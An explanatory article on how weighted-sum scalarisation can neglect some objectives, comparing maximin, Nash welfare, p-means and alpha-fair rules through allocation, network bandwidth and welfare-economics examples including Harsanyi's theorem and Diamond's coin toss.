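# Weighted sums of several objectives: how they can neglect some objectives, and what maximin and other welfare functions change

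## How several objectives are turned into one score

Multi-objective optimisation studies choices that must do well on several measures at once. A transport planner wants low cost and short journeys, the designer of a self-driving car wants speed and a comfortable ride, and a health service wants good results for every group of patients. Such aims usually conflict, so no option is best on all of them and whoever decides needs a rule for comparing options. The usual rule multiplies each objective's score by a weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. That total can rise while one of the objectives gets nothing. Economists and computer scientists have worked out other rules that protect the low scores, but these lower the total or take longer to compute.

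### Objective vectors, Pareto optimality and welfare

An objective vector is the list of scores, one per objective, that a choice achieves. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, describes three people dividing four items, a, b, c and d. The first person values every item at 10. The second values the items at 5, 23, 10 and 1, but the complete set at 100. The third always scores 25, even with no items. If the first person takes c, the second a and b, and the third d, the objective vector is (10, 28, 25). If the second person takes everything, it is (0, 100, 25).

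A scalarisation is any rule that turns an objective vector into one number, which the decision-maker then maximises. The weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation, is the rule

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v₁ to vₙ are the scores and w₁ to wₙ are fixed, non-negative weights that usually add up to 1. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, compare the weights to prices. A mining company can multiply the kilos of each mineral by the price per kilo, and the total is the value of everything it digs up. In the example of the four items, with equal weights, the best division hands everything to the second person. Its total is 125, and the first person has nothing.

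That division is also Pareto-optimal, which means that no other available choice is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of objective vectors of all Pareto-optimal choices. Pareto optimality rules out waste but does not determine which Pareto-optimal choice to make. Endriss points out that it is a weak criterion, because giving everything to a single person will often satisfy it.

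A welfare function is a scalarisation that treats each objective as the utility of a person or group. Maximin maximises the lowest score. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the scores, and maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. In Endriss's example, both maximin and Nash welfare select the allocation with scores (30, 23, 25), where the second person has only item b and the first has the rest. This raises the lowest score to 23 but reduces the total from 125 to 78.

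### Why the sum is the standard choice

*The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues, 2019) calls the weighted sum the simplest and most widely used scalarisation. One reason for its wide use is that, when all weights are positive, the option with the highest total is always Pareto-optimal. If another option were at least as good on every objective and better on one, its total would be higher. This guarantee fails if a weight is zero, because improvements on that objective don't change the total. Some Pareto-optimal options also don't have the highest total under any choice of weights.

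The sum also lets people reuse the tools they have. A route planner who cares about minutes and euros can put one combined cost on every road and run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. The same trick works in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent follows a policy, a rule that says what it does in each situation, and the aim is a high expected total of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. When there are several objectives, the reward at each step is a vector r. Roijers and colleagues show that the weights can move inside the expectation:

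w · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + γ²(w·r₃) + …]

Here w·r is the weighted sum of one step's rewards. The left side is the weighted sum of the long-run scores, which the designer wants to maximise. The right side is the expected total of a single number per step, which standard algorithms maximise. The designer can therefore combine the reward vector into one number before learning begins. At least one optimal policy then depends only on the current situation and involves no randomness.

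Under other scalarisations, the scores of individual steps need not add up to the score of the total. Suppose the rewards are (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next, for a total of (3, 3). With equal weights of 0.5, each step scores 1.5, and these add up to 3, the weighted sum of the total. With the minimum, each step scores 0, but the total scores 3. An agent that received the minimum at every step would therefore earn nothing for alternating between the objectives. To alternate well, it has to remember how much reward each objective has already received. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a shopping assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members disagree and needs to know whose favourite it bought last week. Adding that memory can make the problem so large that it becomes intractable.

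Random outcomes add a second complication, because the designer can either score each run and average the scores, or score the average outcome. The two methods always agree for a weighted sum but can differ for Nash welfare or maximin, so the designer must choose between them. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability to one that always yields slightly less than 0.5 to both users. The random policy scores higher on average outcomes, because its average of (0.5, 0.5) has a Nash welfare of 0.5, but lower run by run, because every run has a Nash welfare of 0. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, recommend scoring each run when a single run is what matters, and scoring the averages when the policy runs many times and rewards accumulate.

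Developers of language models rely on the same property of expectations. They often score a model's answers with reward models, which are trained on human comparisons. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the training objective as a weighted sum of expected rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most work on several objectives reduces the rewards to one number. The first method the paper lists is fixed linear weights.

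Some defences of the sum go beyond convenience. Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which Roijers and colleagues quote, is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) recounts another defence, Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives the sum of utilities from axioms of rational choice. Roijers and colleagues object to the reward hypothesis on practical grounds. The weights may be unknown when learning has to begin, a committee may be unable to agree on them, and people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives.

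### Ten and nothing, or four each

Fan and colleagues use two users and two policies to illustrate how a weighted sum can neglect one user. The first policy gives the first user 10 and the second user 0. The second policy gives each user 4. With equal weights of 0.5, the policies score 5 and 4, so the first policy ranks higher.

Let w be the weight on the first user and 1 − w the weight on the second. Then (10, 0) scores 10w, while (4, 4) scores 4 for any w. So (4, 4) ranks higher only when w is below 0.4, meaning the second user's weight is more than 1.5 times the first's. Maximin gives (10, 0) a score of 0 and (4, 4) a score of 4. Nash welfare gives the same scores, since √(10 × 0) = 0 and √(4 × 4) = 4, so both rank (4, 4) higher.

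There is also a case for maximizing the sum here. Choosing (4, 4) gives up 2 of the 10 available units. If the scores are money and the first user can pay the second, (10, 0) followed by a payment of 5 leaves each user with 5 instead of 4. Each user also averages 5 if the choice recurs many times and the two swap places at random. The case for (4, 4) is strongest where nobody can compensate the loser and the same user loses every time.

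Adjusting the weights to help one user can leave another neglected. Suppose a third policy yields (0, 10). With weights of 0.3 on the first user and 0.7 on the second, (4, 4) beats (10, 0) by 4 to 3, but (0, 10) scores 7 and wins. Fan and colleagues describe an imaginary delivery company whose learning agent maximises completed deliveries. When service gets worse at some locations, the engineers raise the reward for delivering there, and other locations go without service instead.

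### The p-means and the welfare axioms

Between the average and the minimum lies a continuous range of rules, the p-means. For positive scores the p-mean is

((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the formula gives the average. As p goes towards 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as p goes towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. *Optimal Voting* (2026) extends the family in the other direction to "maximax", which counts only the highest score. Fan and colleagues mistakenly print the formula with the division by n outside the power. In that form, the value does not approach Nash welfare as p goes to 0. For any fixed p other than 0, the mistake multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

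The two policies score as follows, with the limiting value wherever a score of 0 makes the formula undefined.

| p | (10, 0) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.63 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| towards 0 (Nash welfare) | 0 | 4 |
| towards minus infinity (minimum) | 0 | 4 |

The winner changes at about p = 0.76.

Economists compare welfare functions by the axioms they satisfy, and three matter most here. Monotonicity requires welfare to rise when one person's utility rises and nobody's falls. Symmetry requires welfare to stay the same when people swap utilities. The Pigou-Dalton principle requires welfare to rise when a better-off person transfers utility to a worse-off one, as in a move from (2, 6) to (4, 4), provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

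The average satisfies monotonicity and symmetry but not the Pigou-Dalton principle because, as Endriss notes, such transfers leave it unchanged. Every p-mean with a finite p below 1 satisfies all three axioms if the scores are positive. If a score is zero, monotonicity can fail, as when Nash welfare gives (10, 0) and (1, 0) the same value. The minimum is symmetric but fails the strict forms of the other two axioms. It gives (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) the same value, and a transfer that turns (1, 2, 6) into (1, 4, 4) leaves it at 1. Leximin satisfies all three, although Endriss notes that no single numerical function can represent it. A weighted sum with unequal weights is not symmetric, and if the better-off person has the larger weight, a Pigou-Dalton transfer lowers the total.

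The Pigou-Dalton principle ranks (5, 5) above (10, 0) because the total is the same and the scores are more equal. It doesn't say how to rank (4, 4) against (10, 0), because (4, 4) has a lower total. The p-mean with p = 0.9 satisfies the principle but ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4). How much of the total to give up to raise the lowest score is a separate decision, which is made in this family by choosing p. When several options tie for the highest total, choosing among them doesn't reduce the total. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* (2020) proves that, in this case, any symmetric, strictly concave function (one that values each extra unit less than the last) ranks the more equal of two options higher if a Pigou-Dalton transfer connects them.

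Axioms also explain why the p-means appear so often. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) shows that only p-means (also called power means) satisfy a slightly strengthened version of the standard axioms of welfare economics. The axioms do not determine p, and Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can lead to a dramatically different policy. They therefore compute a short list of policies for people to choose from. In a public-health example, three policies were enough that, for every p up to 1, at least one reached at least 60% of the best achievable welfare.

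Generalised Gini welfare sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest score. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use it because it satisfies all three axioms, whereas maximin, in their view, often leads to inefficient solutions. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, both (10, 0) and (0, 10) score 3, and (4, 4) scores 4. The larger weight always applies to the worse-off user, so the neglect cannot move from one user to the other as it did with fixed weights. The choice of weights still matters, because with 0.55 and 0.45 the unequal outcomes score 4.5 and (4, 4) still scores 4.

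### Units and baselines

All these rules depend on assumptions about how the scores compare. If the second user's scores triple because someone changed the unit, the two policies become (10, 0) and (4, 12), and the equal-weight sum now ranks the second policy first. Such a rescaling never changes the Nash welfare ranking. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives the example of the price of anarchy, a game-theory measure of how much welfare is lost when players act selfishly. Rescaling one player's utility changes this measure if welfare is the sum of utilities, but not if it is Nash welfare.

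The sum works better than maximin or Nash welfare when it is unclear where zero should be on each user's scale. Adding 5 to the second user's score under both policies changes the scores from (10, 0) and (4, 4) to (10, 5) and (4, 9). The sum still ranks the first policy higher, by the same margin of 2. Maximin and Nash welfare switch to ranking the first policy higher, since 5 exceeds 4 and √50 exceeds √36. Anyone who uses maximin or Nash welfare therefore has to define what a score of zero means.

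### What makes an objective a minority one

A minority objective is one that counts for little in the total. This can happen because few people hold it, its weight is small, or it is hard to improve, and the remedy depends on the cause.

A sum over people gives less weight to an objective when fewer people hold it. If 90 people gain 1 each from one option and 10 people gain 5 each from another, the sum favours the first option by 90 to 50. Treating the two groups as two objectives of equal weight, and scoring each by its average gain, favours the second option by 5 to 1. The demographics of a training dataset can also weight objectives implicitly, so *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) favours a separate dataset for each objective.

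A small weight can limit progress on an objective that everyone shares. At weights of 0.95 and 0.05, one unit of the first objective offsets 19 units of the second. The designer can correct this directly if she notices it. An objective scored from 0 to 1 also has a small weight in practice when it is added to one scored from 0 to 100, even if the written weights are equal.

A weighted sum can neglect an objective that is harder to improve, even when the weights and the numbers of people are equal. Suppose there are six hours of work to allocate, and each hour adds either 5 units to the first objective or 1 unit to the second. Maximizing the equal-weight sum puts all six hours into the first objective and reaches (30, 0). Nash welfare splits the hours evenly and reaches (15, 3), with a total of 18. Maximin puts five hours into the second objective and reaches (5, 5), with a total of 10. In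 the weighted sum, raising the second objective's weight doesn't change the allocation until it exceeds five times the first's, and then all six hours move to the second objective.

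## Sharing a network between one long connection and four short ones

The allocation that maximizes a weighted sum can also jump from one extreme to the other when connections share a network. Suppose four links in a row can each carry 1 unit of traffic per second. One long connection uses all four links, and four short connections each use a different link. If the long connection sends at rate x, each short connection can send at 1 − x, and the objective vector is (x, 1 − x, 1 − x, 1 − x, 1 − x). *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic* (Massoulié and Roberts, 2000) uses this network, with any number of links, to compare rules for sharing capacity.

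### Why the weighted sum leaves someone with nothing

If the long connection gets x and each short one gets 1 − x, the total traffic is x + 4(1 − x), or 4 − 3x. Each unit given to the long connection takes one from each of the four short ones, so the total falls by 3. The total is highest, at 4, when x = 0 and the long connection gets nothing. Massoulié and Roberts say that maximising total traffic often leaves some connections with a rate of zero, which they call a significant drawback.

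A natural remedy is to put a weight w on the long connection and keep a weight of 1 on each short one. The weighted total is then

wx + 4(1 − x) = 4 + (w − 4)x

If w is below 4, increasing x lowers the total, so the best choice is still x = 0. Once w exceeds 4, the total rises with x, so the best choice is x = 1 and all four short connections get nothing. At exactly 4, every split gives a total of 4. Raising the weight from 1 to 3.9 therefore changes nothing, but raising it to 4.1 stops all four short connections.

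This happens because the total changes at a constant rate. An extra unit for the long connection adds w to the total and subtracts 4, whether the connection already has 0 or 0.9. So if the first small shift of capacity raises the total, every later one does too. More generally, when the objective and the constraints are all linear, some corner of the set of possible choices is always optimal. Here the Pareto-optimal splits lie on a straight line between two corners, and at each corner at least one connection gets nothing. With w = 4, x = 1/5 and x = 1/2 are optimal, but so is every other Pareto-optimal split.

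Other constraints can change the corners of the feasible set. If the operator guarantees the long connection at least 0.1, maximizing the unweighted sum gives it exactly 0.1, and the total is 3.7. The guarantee then determines the long connection's share, and someone has to choose the guaranteed level.

There is a good case for x = 0 if a unit of traffic is worth the same on every connection. The long connection uses capacity on four links to deliver one unit, and the same capacity could deliver four units on the short connections. An operator who charges per unit delivered would also earn the most with x = 0. But the case depends on how the operator counts traffic. If she multiplies each unit by the number of links it crosses, as a haulier counts tonne-kilometres, the long connection has a weight of 4 and every split of the capacity gives the same total.

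### Proportional fairness and maximin

Network engineers use the name proportional fairness for maximising Nash welfare, which John Nash derived from axioms about bargaining. In this network the sum of the logarithms is

log x + 4 log(1 − x)

The slope of log x + 4 log(1 − x) is 1/x − 4/(1 − x). Setting this to zero gives 1 − x = 4x, so x = 1/5. The long connection gets 0.2, each short one gets 0.8, and the total is 3.4.

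The logarithm avoids the extremes because it is concave. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, identify concavity as the property that forces fairness between users. An extra unit of rate increases a concave function most where the rate is low. It increases a linear function by the same amount everywhere, and a convex function most where the rate is already high.

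Equivalently, an allocation is proportionally fair if no move to another feasible allocation makes the percentage changes in the connections' rates add up to more than zero. Moving from x = 1/2 to x = 1/5 lowers the long connection's rate by 60% and raises the rate of each of the four short connections by 60%. The changes add up to +180%, so x = 1/2 is not proportionally fair. Moving from x = 1/5 to x = 1/2 raises the long connection's rate by 150% and lowers each short connection's rate by 37.5%, so the changes add up to zero.

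Weights change the shares more gradually when they multiply the logarithms of the rates instead of the rates themselves. With a weight w on the logarithm of the long connection's rate, its best share is x = w/(w + 4). Raising w from 1 to 2 moves the share from 0.2 to 0.33, and a weight of 4 gives 0.5. No positive weight reduces any connection's rate to zero.

Maximin selects x = 1/2, where all five connections get 0.5 and the total is 2.5. Virtamo's lecture notes *Fairness* give a "filling algorithm" that finds the same answer. It starts every connection at zero and raises all the rates together. When a link is full, the connections that use it stay at their current rate, and the other rates keep rising. In this example, all four links fill when every rate reaches 0.5.

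If the fourth link had a capacity of 2, its short connection's rate would keep rising to 1.5 after the other connections' rates had stopped. "Max-min fairness" in the networking literature includes this second stage, so it corresponds to leximin rather than plain maximin.

Mo and Walrand say that the fair split in a network of this kind is controversial. The max-min split gives every connection the same rate, but the long connection then uses more capacity than any other. In the four-link example, it uses half of each link, or 2 units in all, while each short connection uses 0.5. The proportionally fair split instead equalises the capacity each connection uses in this network. The long connection uses 0.2 units on each of the four links, or 0.8 in all, and each short connection also uses 0.8.

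### The alpha-fair family

Mo and Walrand proposed a family of rules that includes both of these. In the simplest version, without weights, the network maximises the sum over all connections of

rate^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

where α is a number from 0 upwards, and the logarithm replaces this expression at α = 1. At α = 0 the sum is total traffic, and as α goes to infinity the best allocation approaches the max-min one. *Controlling congestion on complex networks* (2015) describes α as a way for a planner to understand the trade-off between efficiency and several models of fairness.

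In the four-link network, the best x is where a small increase in the long connection's rate adds as much as it costs the four short ones:

x^(−α) = 4(1 − x)^(−α), so x = 1 / (1 + 4^(1/α))

The family ranks allocations in the same order as the p-means, with p = 1 − α. The table shows how the split changes.

| α | p | Long connection | Each short connection | Total | Loss of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
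| 0 (total traffic) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 3.82 | 4.4% |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 15% |
| 2 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3 | 25% |
| 10 | −9 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 2.6 | 34.9% |
| towards infinity (max-min) | towards minus infinity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 37.5% |

If every connection has a file of size 1 to send, each transfer takes 1/rate seconds, and the rule at α = 2 minimises the sum of the transfer times. The sum is 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 9 seconds at x = 1/3, compared with 10 seconds under both proportional fairness and max-min fairness. Maximising total traffic does worst, because the long transfer never finishes.

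Any α above 0 gives the long connection some share, but at α = 0.1 that share is only about 1/4^10, or one millionth. Replacing the sum with a concave function therefore does not guarantee the long connection a useful share.

### How the rules reached network engineering

Max-min fairness was the classical standard for data networks. Bonald and Proutière (2003), in *Insensitive bandwidth sharing in data networks*, recount how Frank Kelly questioned it and suggested that networks should instead maximise some overall utility. Max-min fairness was also difficult to use in practice, because the filling algorithm requires knowledge of the whole network, and Virtamo notes that the decentralised versions require senders and switches to exchange information.

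Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, show that simple local rules can reach a proportionally fair allocation. Their algorithms generalise a scheme in which each sender raises its rate in steady steps and cuts it by a fraction when there is congestion. They prove that the rates are stable around a proportionally fair optimum, and they interpret the congestion feedback in terms of "shadow prices". A link's shadow price is how much the best achievable sum of logarithms would rise per unit of extra capacity.

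Prices also explain why the long connection gets one fifth. Suppose users pay the same price q per unit of traffic on every link, and each user increases her rate until the next unit is worth what it costs. With logarithmic utility, the next unit is worth 1 divided by the current rate. If the long connection's rate is x, a short connection's user stops where 1/(1 − x) = q. The long connection's user pays on four links, so she stops where 1/x = 4q. Her rate is therefore a quarter of a short connection's rate, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 at a price of 1.25 per link. Each user then spends 1, since 0.8 × 1.25 and 0.2 × 5 are both 1.

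The theory matches the real Internet less closely. TCP, the protocol that controls most Internet traffic, also raises sending rates steadily and cuts them proportionally. But Mo and Walrand report that many researchers had observed TCP giving lower rates to connections that have long round-trip times and cross many bottlenecks. They also cite Hurley and colleagues' finding that Kelly's result depends on the feedback. If senders receive congestion signals in proportion to their rate, the rates settle at a variant of proportional fairness instead.

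Mo and Walrand then designed protocols that come as close to max-min fairness as the designer likes, without changing the routers. Each sender adjusts its window (the number of packets it may have in transit) using only the delays it can measure itself. Their proof of convergence assumes that senders learn about network conditions immediately, so Mo and Walrand also ran simulations with realistic delays.

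Other researchers worked backwards from existing protocols to the function each one maximises. Low, Peterson and Wang (2000), in *Understanding TCP Vegas*, did this for Vegas, a version of TCP, and proved that it settles at a weighted proportionally fair allocation if the network has enough buffer space to hold waiting packets. A protocol's designers may therefore have chosen a welfare function without writing one down.

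### When transfers start and finish

The calculations so far assume five permanent connections. In practice, people start transfers at random times, and each transfer ends when its file has arrived. A rule that slows down long transfers therefore also increases the number of them in progress at once.

Suppose new files arrive on each of the five routes at an average of 0.4 units of data per second. Each link then has an average load of 0.8, which is within its capacity. Massoulié and Roberts derive formulas for proportional fairness, assuming that transfers arrive independently at random. Their formulas give an average of 6 long transfers in progress and 2 short ones on each link, for a total of 14. A long transfer runs at about a third of the speed of a short one.

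The average number of transfers in progress is proportional to the average time a transfer takes, so a lower number is better. In simulations of the line network, Massoulié and Roberts found that max-min fairness gives a lower average than proportional fairness. This reverses the ranking for permanent connections, where proportional fairness carries more traffic. Favouring long transfers even more does not necessarily help, since giving them all the capacity whenever any are present leads to exactly the same average of 14. Massoulié and Roberts say they have no evidence that max-min fairness is better in networks in general.

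If the operator maximises total traffic at every moment and resolves ties in favour of short transfers, long transfers move only when no short transfer is in progress on any link. Each link is free of short transfers 60% of the time, so all four are free together 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the time. Long transfers need 40% of the time to keep up with new arrivals, so the number of unfinished long transfers grows without limit. Bonald and Proutière describe the same effect in some networks, where maximising the average rate at each moment drives the long-run average to zero. Even an operator who cares only about the long-run average therefore has a reason to protect the long transfers here.

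Massoulié and Roberts nevertheless argue that fairness should be a secondary concern. Users care about how long a transfer takes and cannot check whether the network divided its capacity fairly. On a single link, a better policy is to serve whichever transfer has the least data left. In their calculations, this policy made transfers of every size faster than equal sharing did when file sizes varied as widely as they do on the web. When sizes varied less, the largest files took slightly longer.

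They are also sceptical about selling larger weights to users who pay more. In their model of a single link, a user with twice the weight gets clearly better service for small files, but for very large files the average speed approaches the same value whatever the weight. When demand exceeds capacity, they recommend turning away new transfers so that the rest get an acceptable minimum rate.

### The price of fairness

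Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure how much of the total a fair rule gives up. They define the price of fairness as

(highest total − total under the fair rule) / highest total

In the four-link network with permanent connections, this is (4 − 3.4)/4 = 15% for proportional fairness and (4 − 2.5)/4 = 37.5% for max-min fairness. They also prove upper bounds that hold for a wide class of problems with n parties:

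- Proportional fairness: at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n
- Max-min fairness: at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

The bounds depend on two main assumptions. The set of achievable objective vectors must be convex, so any weighted average of two achievable vectors is also achievable. Every party must also be able to reach the same maximum if the rule serves that party alone. The four-link network meets both assumptions, and the shared maximum is a rate of 1.

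| | Loss in the four-link network | Bound for 5 parties | Bound for 100 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 15% | 30.6% | 81% |
| Max-min fairness | 37.5% | 44.4% | 96.1% |

Other networks with five connections come closer to the bounds. With three links, two long connections and three short ones, max-min fairness gives each connection 1/3. The total is 5/3 instead of the maximum of 3, a loss of exactly 4/9, or about 44.4%. With two links, three long connections and two short ones, proportional fairness gives each long connection 0.2 and each short one 0.4. The total is 1.4 instead of the maximum of 2, a loss of 30%.

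The bounds grow with the number of parties, but the actual loss doesn't have to. If the row has 99 links and still only one long connection, there are 100 parties. Proportional fairness loses about 1% of the total and max-min fairness about 49%, far below the bounds of 81% and 96.1%. So a large bound is a weak argument against a fair rule when the planner can calculate the actual loss for the network.

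The price of fairness also measures only the loss in the total rate, not the change in the lowest rate. The lowest rate is 0.5 under maximin, 0.2 under proportional fairness (60% lower), and 0 when the total is maximised. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) treats the choice of objective as a design problem in which both efficiency and fairness matter.

These bounds assume equal maxima and can fail without them. For two parties with equal maxima, the total falls by at most 8.6% under Nash welfare and 11.1% under maximin. In the earlier example of six hours of work, the maxima were 30 and 6, and the total fell by 40% and 67%. Dividing each objective by its own maximum restores the assumption, but it also changes what the total measures. Each hour in the example then adds one sixth to whichever objective it is spent on, so every split, including an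 equal one, has a total of 1.

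## Harsanyi, Rawls and Nash on whether to add up utilities

Adding up traffic assumes that a unit means the same on every connection. Utilities are harder to add, because a utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one person, and it isn't obvious how Ann's numbers relate to Bob's. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a rational and impartial society maximises a sum of utilities. The philosopher John Rawls judged social institutions by the position of their worst-off members. The mathematician John Nash started from assumptions about bargaining and derived a rule that maximises the product of people's gains.

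### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument starts from choices under risk, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) credit him with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty. The theory of expected utility rests on four axioms about preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
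- Independence: if A is better than B, mixing the same chance of C into both does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if she maximised the expected value of a utility function. The zero and the unit of that function are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

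Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied the axioms to society as well as to individuals. He added one link between the two, which economists call Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, social utility W must then have the form

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

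where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities and the other letters are constants.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove a version of this for two people, Ann and Bob, who each receive a fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility is 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is the number a for which she is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, s, is defined the same way. Social utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts.

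Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has half a chance of an apple either way, and Bob has half a chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent, so society is too. The expected social utilities are therefore equal:

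½W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of the pair is the sum of two parts, one for each person. If Bob gets a coconut in any case, Ann's apple is as good as her lottery, so W(apple, coconut) = a × W(banana, coconut). The same reasoning applies to Bob. With w for W(banana, coconut) and v for W(coconut, banana), the result is

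W(apple, strawberry) = wa + vs

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this without stating it. The theorem still holds without this assumption, but the weights may not be unique.

Maximin must violate one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose one coin toss gives two people utilities of (1, 1) or (0, 0), and another gives them (1, 0) or (0, 1). If society takes the minimum in each outcome and then averages, the tosses score 0.5 and 0, even though both people are indifferent between them. If it takes the minimum of the expected utilities, both tosses score 0.5, but independence fails because (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 0 while an even mixture of them scores 0.5. Nash welfare gives the same scores and has the same problem.

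### The weights and the comparison of utilities

Pareto indifference alone doesn't require the weights to be positive. A society that maximised Ann's utility minus Bob's would satisfy it, because whenever both are indifferent between two options, the difference between their utilities is the same in each. Harsanyi acknowledged in a note that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger condition, that a lottery is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone, which makes every weight positive.

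Even positive weights are meaningless until the units of utility are fixed, because rescaling Ann's utilities has the same effect as changing her weight. Equal weights therefore don't imply equal treatment unless a unit of Ann's utility matches a unit of Bob's. Anyone who cites the theorem to defend averaging the utilities of people who rate a language model's answers also needs an argument for how to scale those utilities.

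Harsanyi made that argument with a thought experiment. An observer chooses between two societies without knowing who she will be, and she has the same chance, 1/n, of taking each person's place. If she maximises expected utility, she picks the society with the higher average utility, which is also the one with the higher sum if the population is fixed. She has to take on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi (1975), *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, gives the example of a dormitory that serves a lot of fish, where a fair judge asks whether the students like fish, not whether she does.

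To compare utilities in this way, the observer must estimate how well off she would be with another person's body, upbringing and position. Harsanyi thought this possible in principle because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. People make such comparisons all the time when they decide whom to help. His later encyclopedia article, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), gives the example of deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He conceded that some comparisons may be impossible, such as judging whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves, but he thought that economists had exaggerated the difficulty.

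### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to applying the independence axiom to society. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible prize, which gives a utility of 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Society can give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. The expected sum of utilities is 1 in both cases, so Harsanyi's rule ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

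The independence axiom rules out a preference for the toss. Society is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1) because the two people have equal claims. Independence then implies that a fair toss between these outcomes is exactly as good as (1, 0) for certain. A society that prefers the toss therefore values something about the lottery that neither outcome contains.

Harsanyi replied in another 1975 paper that people who decide for society should follow higher standards of rationality than they do in their private affairs. A practical argument also supports the axiom. If the coin favours Ann, society is back at (1, 0), which it considered worse than tossing the coin, so it seems to have a reason to toss again. Diamond's supporters can answer that Bob has now had his chance and a second toss would take away Ann's prize.

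Harsanyi's side can also include fairness in the description of the outcomes. If Bob resents losing without a chance, his utility is below 0 when Ann simply receives the prize, and the toss then has the higher sum. This works when people mind the unfairness, but not when a biased decision is never discovered. The two sides disagree about whether the unfairness matters in that case.

### A sum of utilities is not a sum of goods

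The sum of utilities can favour an equal distribution of money even though it is indifferent to how utility is distributed. If two people share €100 and each gets a utility of √x from €x, giving everything to one of them yields a total utility of 10, while an equal split yields 2√50, or about 14.1. The equal split has the higher total because each person's first euros add more utility than later ones, and the utilities already include these diminishing returns.

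The result changes when people get different utility from the same amount of money. Suppose Ann gets utility 2√x from €x, while Bob, whose illness makes money less useful to him, gets √y from €y. The next euro adds 1/√x to Ann's utility and 1/(2√y) to Bob's. These are equal when x = 4y, so maximizing the sum gives Ann €80 and Bob €20.

| Rule applied to utilities | Ann's money | Bob's money | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total utility |
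|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | €80 | €20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Nash welfare (zero = no money) | €50 | €50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Maximin | €20 | €80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

Maximizing the sum of utilities leaves Bob worse off because he gets less utility from each euro and also receives fewer euros. Maximin gives him enough euros to make the utilities equal, which lowers the total utility by a fifth.

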